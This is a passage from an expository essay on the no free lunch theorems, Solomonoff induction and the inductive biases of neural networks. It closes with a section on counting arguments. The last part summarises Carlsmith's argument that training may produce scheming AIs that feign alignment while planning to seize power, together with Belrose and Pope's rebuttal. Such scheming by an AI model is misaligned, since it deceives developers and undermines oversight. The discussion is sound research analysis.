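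No computer can run this algorithm exactly because, as with Solomonoff induction, that would require deciding which programs ever finish. Lattimore and Hutter suggest using ordinary compression software to estimate complexity instead.

### A straight line and a cubic

Lattimore and Hutter's first theorem assumes that simple functions are more probable, and their second is useful only if the target function is simple. Ebtekar and colleagues ask what could justify expecting simplicity. In their example, which uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18 with arithmetic that wraps around at 19, "the label equals the input" and the cubic x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 both fit the three known labels.

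A statistician might reject the cubic because cubics can fit almost anything. Of the 19⁴ = 130,321 rules of the form ax³ + bx² + cx + d, 19 will fit whatever three labels are observed. The 361 straight lines, ax + b, together fit only one in 19 of the possible sets of three labels, so when a line does fit, that seems to be evidence for it.

But the cubic also belongs to a family of 361 rules of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. This family, too, can fit only one in 19 sets of labels. Standard guarantees against overfitting (doing well on the training data and badly on new data) depend on the size of the family, so they are the same for both families. We can't learn from them which family contains a good approximation to the target.

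The second family looks rigged because Ebtekar and colleagues took its first two terms from a rule they had built to fit the data. They ask why the straight lines don't look equally rigged. If we set aside our preference for lines, the two families are in the same position, because each works well if the target belongs to it and badly if it belongs to the other. A preference for low-degree polynomials isn't a general answer either. "Round down to a multiple of ten" is a simple rule, but expressing it on these 19 numbers takes a polynomial of degree ten or more.

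### Why experience and evolution cannot supply the first bias

People usually defend a preference for simple rules by saying that it has worked before. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument behind the no free lunch theorem also applies to this defence. Suppose a learner faces ten problems on the eight three-bit inputs and learns each complete target function before starting the next problem. The first nine functions are all "first bit". The tenth can still be any of the 256 functions, and exactly one of the possible histories that begin this way ends in each, so the count does not favour a simple tenth function.

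Suppose there are N problems, each with n inputs and k labels. After the first m problems, every possible function comes next in the same number of continuations, k^((N−m−1)n). The proof treats each problem's number as an input and its entire function as the label, then applies the original theorem. If all sequences of problems count equally, past success with simple rules is no evidence that the next rule will be simple.

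The same argument applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with some function on the 19 numbers. The creatures face one number each day, and those whose functions map that number to itself survive. The first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11. If the initial population contains every function equally often, one creature in 6,859 survives the three days. On the fourth day, when the number is new, only one in 19 of the survivors gets it right, the same share as among creatures that never faced selection.

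Evolution does work if the initial population is uneven. Suppose one creature in a thousand starts with the function "the label equals the input" and the rest have random functions. After three days, 87 percent of the survivors have that function, and about 88 percent survive the fourth day. Selection can strengthen a useful bias, but only if it is present at the start. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that chemistry provided it, because molecules form simple computing devices more readily than complicated ones.

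This is a plausible explanation of why our biases work, but it can't justify them to a sceptic, because we relied on those same biases to learn the chemistry.

### Simplicity from an information vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring how accessible a rule is to an observer who already has certain information, rather than looking for an absolute measure of simplicity. They call this information the observer's information vantage point. In their example, an observer with no relevant information needs the whole text of *Hamlet*. One with decompression software needs only a compressed file, one with internet access needs a short download command, and one who has memorised the play needs only its title.

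In the formal version, the universal computer has an extra read-only tape that holds everything available to the observer, such as programming languages, data sets and a copy of the web. Solomonoff's weights then apply to programs that can read this tape. A rule is accessible if a short program can produce it using the tape. In the example with 19 numbers, a simple program can select "the label equals the input" when given only the observation that 4 goes to 4. No accessible program would select the cubic until it had been given all three observations.

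They then prove a bound on how far any rival can beat this predictor. For every rival and every possible sequence of data,

predictor's loss − rival's loss ≤ I + a constant,

where I is the number of bits by which access to the rival's code would improve the predictor's own performance on the data. The constant depends only on the choice of universal computer.

Suppose the task is to predict 1,000 match results that are as unpredictable as coin flips. The predictor loses about 1,000 bits. A rival with the results written into its code loses nothing, but its code contains 1,000 bits of information about them. Another rival's code might contain a million random digits. Solomonoff's original bound would allow this rival a lead of over a million bits because its program is long. The new bound allows it almost none, because random digits contain no information about the matches.

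On its own, this bound is close to a definition. "Information about the data" means whatever would help this predictor, so any rival that beats it by a wide margin counts as having some. A second theorem adds substance by showing that a short program can't reliably write a rival that has much information about the data, even with access to random numbers. If the program that writes the rival is r bits long, the chance that the rival has more than r + 20 bits of such information is below one in a million, again apart from a constant. Engineers can therefore give a predictor only information they already have.

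These results hold for every sequence, so they don't depend on the world being orderly, but they don't guarantee accurate predictions. On a patternless sequence, neither the predictor nor any rival without advance information does better than guessing.

Another limit, which Ebtekar and colleagues call important, is that the bound applies to losses measured in bits, while Wolpert's theorem counts wrong answers. When losses are measured in bits, an uncertain predictor can hedge by giving both outcomes a probability near one half. But for any predictor that must answer 0 or 1, some sequence makes every answer wrong, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time on that sequence. Those two programs have almost no information about the sequence, so the bound fails for error counts. The reply is that constructing the sequence requires the incomputable predictor itself, so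 the sequence is unlikely to arise naturally.

### The choice of language

Program length depends on the language, so changing the toy language can reverse the learner's predictions. If we replace the named rule "first bit" with "the first bit on the five training inputs, the opposite on the other three", the language still has eight named rules and can still express all 256 functions. But after the same five labels, the new rule has four fifths of the weight, and a learner that follows the weights predicts the opposite of the first bit on the other three inputs with the same 90 percent confidence. Any prior can be written as a preference for short descriptions by giving shorter codes to whatever the prior makes more probable.

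Defenders of Solomonoff induction usually cite the invariance theorem, which shows that switching languages changes program lengths by at most a fixed amount. If that amount is 1,000 bits, the predictor based on the worse language loses at most about 1,000 bits more than the other, however long the sequence. This extra loss is negligible over a billion predictions but could make the first thousand useless.

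Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed languages that can make AIXI act very badly. AIXI is a theoretical agent that uses a prior like Solomonoff's to choose actions that maximise its reward. In one construction, the prior gives a high probability to a world in which any departure from some fixed policy brings zero reward forever. As long as the policy earns more than a small amount, the agent never departs from it, and so never learns that the penalty isn't real. The policy can be any computable one, including doing nothing.

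Wrong guesses do less harm in prediction, because a predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed. But Leike and Hutter point out a similar problem. When a computable rule determines the sequence, the number of wrong guesses is at most about the length of the shortest program for it. If someone picks a language with no programs shorter than m bits, this limit does not rule out getting all of the first m guesses wrong. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that a universal prior can distribute probability in any way one likes over sequences of any given length.

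Nobody has found a neutral language. Leike and Hutter describe how Markus Müller tried to rank universal computers by how easily they simulate one another, and proved that no stable ranking of this kind exists. One could instead require short translations to and from a reference language, but then the choice of reference language needs a justification.

Ebtekar and colleagues reply that observers should put every language they have on the extra tape. A program then needs only a short pointer to the best one, which takes a couple of bits if there are three. This deals with the worry about picking the wrong language from those available, but it doesn't show that any of them suits the world. An observer whose tape is full of misleading rules satisfies the same bound as everyone else, because a better-equipped rival's lead counts as information that the observer lacked.

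### A predictor that no computer can run

Sterkenburg examines Solomonoff induction using two requirements that go back to Putnam. A universal method should eventually learn every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable. No method meets both, because for every computable predictor there is some computable pattern on which all its guesses are wrong. Hassabis's claim faced the same obstacle.

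Solomonoff induction meets the first requirement but fails the second. One can approximate M(x) by running all programs side by side and adding a program's weight when it prints x, so the estimate only rises towards the true value. But a prediction is the ratio of two such estimates, so it can move up or down at any time. It eventually converges, but nobody can tell how close it is at any given moment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that for some variants of the prior, and some universal computers, even this kind of convergence is impossible.

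In practice the user has to stop the calculation and act. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, so there is some computable pattern it fails to predict. Approximation also takes a lot of computation. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a version that gives each n-bit program a fraction 2^(−n) of the computing time. It can compete with any predictor whose program is short and fast, but a 100-bit program would get only about one part in 10³⁰ of the time.

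Researchers have looked for approximations of Solomonoff induction that take less computation. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to imitate it, using the output of random programs as training data. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains how to predict sequences efficiently, assuming computers can feasibly estimate time-bounded complexity, which counts only programs that finish within a time limit.

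Sterkenburg doubts that approximating the ideal is useful advice, because every computable predictor already approximates some version of it. For any predictor, one can design a universal language in which only that predictor runs within the time limit. Good and bad methods therefore both approximate ideals, though the ideals are based on different languages.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) argues that the defence against the language objection also conflicts with the defence against incomputability. Defenders answer the language objection by saying that predictors based on different languages come to agree as data accumulate. They answer the incomputability objection by recommending computable approximations, but these approximations don't always come to agree.

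### What replaces the uniform prior

*Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg 2016) argues that Solomonoff induction assumes that the data come from a computable process, which may be random, and not that the world is simple, as critics often say. The guarantee against rivals requires only that every program has some positive weight. If a particular 1,000-bit program had a weight of 1/4 and the shortest program a weight of 2^(−1000), the mixture would still eventually learn every computable pattern, though it would take longer to learn the simplest one. The long-run success of Solomonoff induction is therefore no argument for Occam's razor.

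The assumption of a computable process is broad, but it conflicts with the uniform prior. There are only countably many programs, so under a uniform prior over infinite sequences, the probability that some program prints the sequence we observe is zero. Sterkenburg thinks it is hard to judge whether nature is computable in this sense. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who said that nature, as far as he knows, isn't bound by the limits on what statisticians can compute.

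The theorems still hold. If every sequence is weighted equally, no predictor, including Solomonoff's, does better on average than always predicting 50-50. Lattimore and Hutter get a different result by replacing the uniform prior with one that favours short programs. Which problems this prior favours depends on the language the programs are written in, as the toy language shows, although Lattimore and Hutter call its bias universal because it favours no class of structured problems over another.

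Like Schurz, Ebtekar and colleagues instead compare a predictor with the rivals its user could have chosen. They agree that any method that makes meaningful predictions starts with a bias that didn't come from data. In their theory, that bias comes from the universal computer and the contents of the tape. Their argument gives people a reason not to envy methods they couldn't have found, but it doesn't show that the methods they can find will work. Sterkenburg concludes that researchers would learn more by working out which bias a given learning method has and which kinds of data it suits.

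## What the theorems imply for the design of neural networks

Neural networks, the learning systems behind most of today's AI, pass an input through layers of simple connected units to produce an output. Training adjusts the connection strengths, called weights, until the outputs match the training data. Large networks also do well on new inputs. No learner could do that under a uniform prior, so their success must depend on an inductive bias that suits the data people give them.

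That inference is sound. The theorems don't imply that engineers must build knowledge of each field into the networks they design for it, though many people go further and conclude this.

### Explanations that the theorem rules out

The sound inference is enough to reject some popular explanations of why networks work, including the common belief among students that they work because a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function. In the example with eight inputs and five known labels, a network that can represent all 256 functions can represent all eight completions, including the seven wrong ones. This flexibility doesn't make training more likely to end at the right completion.

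An explanation that would be equally true of a network trained on coin flips can't account for predictions that beat chance. "Networks have billions of parameters" fails this test, sometimes called the no free lunch razor, and so does "training reduces the error to zero". To pass, an explanation has to include both which functions the network tends to learn and what the data are like.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, discusses a 2016 experiment in which image networks learned random labels without error. The same kind of network classified new pictures well when trained on the correct labels. In the terms of *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020), the random labels tested only a model's support, which is the range of datasets it can fit, and not its inductive biases, which are the relative probabilities it gives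 those datasets in advance.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, changed a network's bias while leaving its support alone. Their inputs were the 128 strings of seven bits, which allow about 3×10³⁸ yes-or-no functions, and their ten-layer network could represent all of them. A network's weights start at random values, and the researchers varied how widely these were spread. With a narrow spread, random weights strongly favoured functions with short descriptions. With a wide spread, the preference was much weaker. (They estimated description length with a compression method.)

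Each network learned the labels of 64 inputs perfectly and then predicted the other 64. About 2×10¹⁹ functions fit the known labels, and a learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance. The network with the narrow spread made far fewer errors than the one with the wide spread when the target function was simple, but all the learners did badly when it was very complex. Universal approximation can't explain the difference between the two networks, because both could represent the same functions.

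### The case for building in structure

In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, Goyal and Bengio (2020) take the theorem to show that a learner needs some preferences among functions, and they ask which ones would help a machine understand the world as people do. Engineers already build several such preferences into neural networks. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so it treats a cat in the left corner like a cat in the right one. A recurrent network applies the same rule at every time step.

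Goyal and Bengio want to give neural networks additional preferences modelled on conscious human thought. A network might favour explanations in which high-level variables cause one another, each variable depends on only a few others, and a change in circumstances affects only a few causes. Goyal and Bengio contrast E = mc², which holds everywhere, with the rule that GDP grows by 5 percent a year, which may hold for one country for a while. A network that favours rules of the first kind should perform better in new circumstances.

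These preferences apply across fields. Goyal and Bengio hope that a few principles, rather than a long list of tricks, can explain intelligence. They also argue that more data and computing power won't be enough without further biases. The theorem can't establish this, because existing networks already have biases and it can't show whether those are good enough.

Goyal and Bengio describe built-in structure as "training data in disguise". A Go board, for example, has eight rotations and reflections that make no difference to the game. A program with this symmetry built in can learn from one position what another program would need eight to learn. They add that the advantage may shrink on very large datasets, where flaws in a prior are also most apparent.

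Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, relies on the theorem even less. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he treats cognition as the product of experience and of innate algorithms, representations, and knowledge. He uses the theorem only to show that some innate algorithms are necessary. The rest of his case is empirical. For example, he cites a study in which human fetuses, late in pregnancy, could tell upright faces from upside-down ones.

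He also examines AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described as starting "tabula rasa", or from a blank slate. Marcus lists what the programmers had supplied: the rules, the board layout, convolution, and a tree search that looks ahead through possible moves. They also supplied the board's symmetries for Go but not for chess, because chess lacks them.

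DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games had much less built in than its Go program. Marcus suspects that the Atari program would have failed at Go, and infers that the extra structure explains part of the Go program's success, but he has no test result to support this. He proposes ten elements that AI might need from the start, including objects, causality and cost-benefit analysis. He concedes that nobody has searched systematically for the innate knowledge that would help most. LeCun, who debated him in 2017, said that none of the ten had to be innate. Marcus answers with LeCun's own 1989 work on convolution, which started from the premise that good generalisation requires some built-in knowledge of the task.

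### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) makes the best-known argument on the other side in *The Bitter Lesson*, drawing on 70 years of AI research. In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat methods based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that built-in knowledge helps at first but later holds back progress, while methods that can use more computation keep improving because computation keeps getting cheaper.

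Sutton would build in only "the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity". He would leave out space, objects and symmetries, among other things, while Marcus's list includes all three in some form.

Sutton can accept that every learner has a bias. He notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, and any method of search or learning favors some solutions over others. He is arguing about which biases are worth an engineer's time, and his evidence is a record of past projects, so the theorem neither supports nor refutes his argument.

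Sutton counts the Go programs as a victory for search and learning, while Marcus counts their tree search as innate structure, so part of their disagreement is about labels. DeepMind later removed some of what Marcus called innate when it built MuZero, which learned Go without being given the rules but still used a tree search.

### What real datasets have in common

Even if every learner needs a bias, one bias might serve many fields whose data have something in common. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues looked for shared structure by compressing datasets. They reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, including the program that unpacks it, but only to 837 megabytes after shuffling the data. A file drawn at random from all files of the collection's uncompressed size would have less than a 1 in 10 to the power of 1.29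 billion chance of compressing to 393 megabytes.

Wolpert's theorem concerns labels, so it matters more whether someone who already has the inputs can compress the labels. One way to do this is to store a trained network in compressed form, along with the information needed to correct its predictions. Listing one of ten labels for each of 50,000 images takes about 21 kilobytes, so the network and corrections together must take less. Goldblum and colleagues achieved large savings on two collections of small photographs and on most of the tables they tried. With uniformly random labels, the chance of saving even 100 bits is below 1 in 10²⁹.

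They also proved their own no free lunch theorem. If the labels are uniformly random, almost certainly no classifier with a short description fits them much better than guessing. For a million yes-or-no labels and a network that takes 10,000 bits to describe, the loss is at least about 0.99 bits per label, compared with 1 bit for guessing.

In another experiment they took tables from fields such as click prediction and airline delays, and turned each row into a picture with one pixel per feature. They then trained small convolutional networks on the pictures. Neighbouring pixels in these pictures have no special relation, so the assumption that makes convolution useful for photographs is false. The networks predicted new rows well anyway, and a guarantee based on their compressed size accounts for most of that performance:

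test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n).

Here K is the network's compressed length in bits, n is the number of training examples, and the guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ. For a network of 1,000 bits and 100,000 examples, the gap between the two errors is at most 5.9 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. For a network of 100,000 bits, which could memorise a yes-or-no label for every example, the limit is 59 points, which is too large to be useful.

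This is good evidence that a useful bias need not be tailored to its field, although it doesn't show that convolution is the best choice for tables. The tables came from a public collection, and people tend to publish datasets they expect a machine to learn from, so these tables may have more structure than data usually do. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure their findings hold for all datasets.

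They also tested whether language models favour simple sequences. They tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on number sequences generated by short formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 as i goes from 0 to 3. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula.

GPT-3 could have acquired this preference from its training text, so they also tested versions of the older GPT-2 whose weights were still random. Each model generated 100,000 strings of 100 bits. In this test, a string's complexity is the length of the shortest pattern that produces it by repetition, so 010101… has a complexity of 2.

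| Source of the strings | Mean complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 98.36 |
| GPT-2 Large, untrained | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Base, trained | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Medium, trained | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained | 46.34 |

The untrained model's preference is statistically clear but lowers the mean by only 0.4 percent, while training lowers it by more than half. By this measure, nearly all of the trained model's preference came from the data.

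The mean can hide a strong preference for the simplest strings, though. If one string in 10,000 consisted of 100 identical bits, the mean would fall by only about 0.01, yet the chance of such a string under the uniform distribution is about 1 in 6×10²⁹. In tests with ten-bit strings, untrained models produced simple strings exponentially more often. They could also predict the next bit of simple strings better than chance, although their average accuracy over all 1,024 strings must be one half.

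### One flexible learner for many problems

Engineers usually choose a small model for a small dataset and a large one for a large dataset. Goldblum and colleagues tried to avoid the choice by combining a small image network, GoogLeNet, with a large one, ViT-B/16. They took a weighted average of the two networks' outputs, with a penalty for relying on the large one. Their smaller datasets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and their much larger one was ImageNet.

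| Accuracy on new images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Combination | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

The combination matches the better network on two datasets and falls 3 points short on the third. The demonstration is modest because engineers designed both networks for images and the researchers fitted the weighting separately to each dataset.

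Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simple solutions can serve many problems. The field's history supports this. Engineers once used separate designs for images, text and tables, and now use the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for all three. Goldblum and colleagues add that in discussions of which biases to build in, "the no free lunch theorems should play no part". They are right that the theorems give no reason to tailor a learner to each field. But the razor is still useful for judging explanations, and the compressibility of real labels is informative only because random labels are unlearnable.

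Wilson, one of the four co-authors, later developed the idea of a soft inductive bias. A hard bias excludes some functions altogether, while a soft one only makes them less preferred. His main example is a polynomial with many terms, which the learner fits by minimising

misfit to the data + Σ γ^j w_j²,

where w_j is the coefficient of x^j and γ is greater than 1. The penalty grows with j, so the learner uses high powers only when the data require them. In Wilson's tests, a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty of this kind did at least as well as a 2nd-order one and an unpenalised 15th-order one, whatever the amount of data. The coin-flip prior in the eight-input example was also a soft bias, since it gave extra weight to "first bit" but left all 256 functions possible.

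Mingard and colleagues compared a hard limit on complexity with a soft preference for simplicity by discarding every function above some limit. For the learner that picks at random, error rose steadily as they raised the limit past the complexity of the target. For the network with the strong preference for simplicity, the limit made little difference once it was high enough to include the target. The soft preference served the same purpose as the hard limit without requiring anyone to know the target's complexity in advance.

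Designers can treat knowledge of a field in the same way. Wilson describes networks with a mild preference for rotational symmetry. They often did as well as networks with exact symmetry when the data were symmetrical, and much better when the symmetry was only approximate. An engineer who agrees with Marcus about which structure is useful can therefore build it in as a mild preference that the data can override, which would answer much of Sutton's objection.

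### How strong the preference should be

The number of functions with a complexity of K bits roughly doubles with each extra bit. Suppose a network gives each function a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), where α measures the strength of its preference for simplicity. All the functions of complexity K together then have a weight of about

2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

If α is 1, every level of complexity has the same total weight. If α is 0.9, the functions with 120 bits of complexity are together about 1,000 times as likely as those with 20 bits, and if α is 0.5, they are about 10¹⁵ times as likely. Even a slightly weaker preference for simplicity therefore gives complex functions far more total weight than simple ones.

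Mingard and colleagues found that the network with the narrow spread was close to the balanced case. In the network with the wide spread, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this wasn't enough to make up for how few of them there are. Training usually ended at a function more complex than the target. They saw a similar pattern with handwritten digits and small photographs. They couldn't make the preference for simple functions much stronger than normal, but they expect that too strong a preference would make complex functions hard to learn.

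Simplicity can also be a reason for distrust. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a trivial solution to a problem that has puzzled engineers for decades probably relies on some superficial feature of the training data.

The best strength may also depend on how much data there is. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, consider a network that has to sort photographs into water birds and land birds. The background usually gives the answer away, but it misleads when a duck is standing on a lawn. They suppose that a network settles on whichever rule has the lowest total cost,

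bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits per label,

where N is the number of training examples. Say the background rule takes 100 bits to describe and costs 0.5 extra bits per label, while a rule based on the bird's shape takes 1,100 bits and costs 0.1. The background rule is cheaper up to 2,500 examples. A third rule, which also memorises the peculiarities of each place in the photographs, might take 11,100 bits and cost nothing extra, so it becomes the cheapest beyond 100,000 examples. Only between those two numbers does the network use the rule that still works in new places.

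Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks. As the amount of data grew, real networks switched between features in the order the theory predicted. The same preference for simplicity makes a network more likely to use a shortcut when data are scarce. It also keeps the network from memorising until there are enough examples to justify the longer rule.

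### Where the bias comes from

The theorem does not show where a successful bias comes from. Mingard and colleagues point to how weights translate into functions. The functions their networks learned closely resembled those produced by random weights that happened to fit the data, so the training algorithm seems to add relatively little to the bias. Wilson agrees, citing an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until some fitted the data. The resulting networks were competitive with trained ones. Common training penalties may also contribute. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping the weights small already amounts to a strong preference for short programs.

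Others look for the answer in the structure of real-world problems. Poggio and Gabrieli (2026), in *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, argue that any function a computer can evaluate efficiently consists of small parts with few inputs each. They call this property sparse compositionality, and conclude that a deep network with a matching structure is the natural model for such functions. A table for an arbitrary yes-or-no function of 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ entries, but a function built as a tree of two-input parts needs only 99 tables with four entries each.

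But a function can be easy to compute and still impossible to learn in practice. A modern cipher with a secret key runs efficiently, so it has a compositional structure, but its designers built it so that someone who sees many of its inputs and outputs can't predict the next output. Poggio and Gabrieli's second principle, genericity, would exclude such cases. They conjecture that the functions we care about contain simple signals that training can follow.

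They also write that no finite learner could generalise without sparse compositional structure, but this claim is too strong. In the earlier example, where each label is 0 with 90 percent probability, the target function almost certainly has no compact structure, yet always answering 0 is right about 90 percent of the time.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, doubt that simplicity explains the success of neural networks at all. Classical learning theory proves that if a learner chooses from a sufficiently simple class of rules, its training error is a good guide to its error on new data. According to newer accounts, networks choose individually simple models from an enormous class, but Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity to good predictions. They think that calling it "simplicity" makes a substantial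 assumption look like a familiar principle.

Wilson could reply that the guarantee based on compressed size is such a theorem. But it holds for any code fixed before seeing the data, including one that gives short descriptions to functions most people would find complicated. The guarantee is useful only if the models that fit the data are short in the chosen code, and the theorem doesn't explain why they would be. Sterkenburg makes a related point about Mingard and colleagues' work. Every predictor favours what is simple by some measure, so identifying a network's simplicity bias is only a starting point. Still, Mingard and colleagues fixed their measure, varied the bias and saw predictions improve or worsen as a result. Their experiments show that this bias suits simple targets and probably some standard image collections, but they don't explain why such data occur in the world.

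Some of a network's bias comes from earlier data. The trained GPT-2 models acquired most of their measured preference for repetition from text. Wilson reports that a language model trained to complete text can also forecast numerical series about as well as models built for that purpose. But a network can acquire a bias from data only if it already has some bias, and the same is true of an evolving population.

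Researchers also supply bias through trial and error. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a statistician who tests hypotheses one after another introduces a bias by choosing which to try. If the hypotheses were random, one that passed the test would still fail on further data. Engineers have been choosing and discarding network designs for decades, so even a general-purpose design such as the transformer reflects much human judgement.

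How much more to build in depends on the data available. A hospital with 200 scans of a rare disease may need a network that already treats a tumour the same way wherever it appears in the image. A company with millions of scans can let the network learn this from the data.

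## Counting arguments about what training will produce

Neural networks do well on new inputs even though almost all the functions that fit their training data would do badly. Two arguments about the future of AI still rely on the size of a space of possibilities. One concludes that learning from data can't produce human-like intelligence, and the other that training will probably produce AI systems with goals we don't share. Both are related to the no free lunch theorems, but neither uses Wolpert's results or the textbook theorem. Critics say both arguments wrongly treat the outcome as if it were drawn at random from the possibilities.

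### A claimed proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

The case against learning comes with a formal proof, by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of what people do in different situations, and can use any learning method, present or future. Each situation is a string of n bits. She has to find a program of at most K bits that satisfies

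P(the program does something a person might do) ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n),

where |B| is the number of possible behaviours and |B_s| is the number that people might show in situation s. The fraction is the success rate of a random choice. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. She doesn't even have to succeed every time.

The proof relies on a result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara. In the problem he studied, inputs have yes-or-no labels, and either a short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than chance. Hirahara proved that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a huge family of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the labelled inputs and test the resulting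 program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, she would know she was in the first case. So she can't have such a method unless computer scientists are wrong about those problems.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that fails to match human behaviour even approximately. They illustrate the scale of the problem with a fifteen-minute conversation, which has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges takes this figure to be the core of their argument and replies that nearly all of those possibilities are nonsense that no algorithm would ever output, and that the same reasoning would rule out phone autocorrect.

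That reply addresses the illustration but not the proof, which doesn't use the figure. A large number of situations isn't an obstacle in itself. There are also 10²⁷⁰ pairs of whole numbers with up to 135 digits, and a program of a few lines can add the two numbers in any pair.

The proof doesn't weight possibilities equally either. It is a worst-case result, like the textbook theorem, but it also assumes that a short program exists. With unlimited computing time, a learner with a moderate number of examples could test every short program and keep the one with the fewest errors. But there are more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of up to 1,000 bits, so the learner lacks the time to test them all, even with enough data. A good cipher is secure because attackers face the same lack of computing time.

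### What the proof leaves out

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Guerzhoy (2024) found that Dr. Ingenia's examples come from human behaviour in the story, but the proof requires her method to work on whatever examples Hirahara's problem supplies. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on those examples. The proof therefore shows only that some functions are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

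Guerzhoy tests this by replacing human-like intelligence with the task of labelling photographs in ImageNet. Every step of the proof applies equally to this task, yet neural networks have done well on ImageNet since 2012. They succeed because photographs have a structure that suits the networks' inductive bias. Human behaviour has structure too. For example, a record of human chess moves has to follow the rules of chess.

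Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that human behaviour is unusually broad, since they point out that people with pen and paper can in principle compute anything computable. The examples might then include some of the hard functions. Guerzhoy considers this reply. A person can encrypt a message with a secret random key, and no learner without the key could predict the result, but nobody would say the learner had therefore failed to be human-like. If the examples include the person's written working, the task may become much easier. To make the reply succeed, van Rooij and colleagues would have to find some part of human behaviour that is both impossible to learn efficiently and interesting in its own right.

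Van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing systems make many errors under rigorous testing, as their theorem predicts. But the theorem's standard is far lower than freedom from error. On yes-or-no behaviours with one human answer, a program would meet it by being right 51 percent of the time, however complex the situations became. A long list of mistakes therefore doesn't show that a system falls short of the standard.

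The journal that published the proof has since published Guerzhoy's reply. In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy adds that physical processes on Earth did produce creatures with human language. If producing such creatures is intractable, either something exponentially unlikely happened or the standard belief about hard problems is false. This argument is less convincing than the one about ImageNet because, unlike Dr. Ingenia, evolution never had to match a pattern of behaviour fixed in advance. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that learning can't succeed.

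### More schemers than non-schemers

Equal weights matter much more in an argument about what AI systems will want. An AI is scheming if it pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power and pursue its own. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, gave a careful version of the argument in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) quotes and criticizes that version.

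Carlsmith writes that an AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward in training. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because such a goal gives it a reason to behave well until it is free to act. More kinds of schemer than non-schemer would therefore earn high reward, so other things being equal, we should expect training to select a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a looser version of this argument. Since there seem to be "lots of ways" to end up with a schemer, he gives scheming substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that this is "not especially principled".

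Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

functions fit the examples. The share of these that get more than half of the other sums right is below 1 in 10 to the power of 184 million. If training picked from them at random, the network would almost certainly have learned nothing about addition, but it did well on new sums.

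Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding a network for failing on examples held back from training. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Their weights were often close to those from ordinary training, which gave 98.5 percent accuracy on new data.

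We can't infer that training will produce something merely because there are more ways to produce it. Belrose and Pope attribute this error to the principle of indifference, which led to three different answers about the cube factory. They also think the looser version of Carlsmith's argument fails in the same way, since researchers once had the same vague feeling that there are lots of ways to overfit, and it was misleading.

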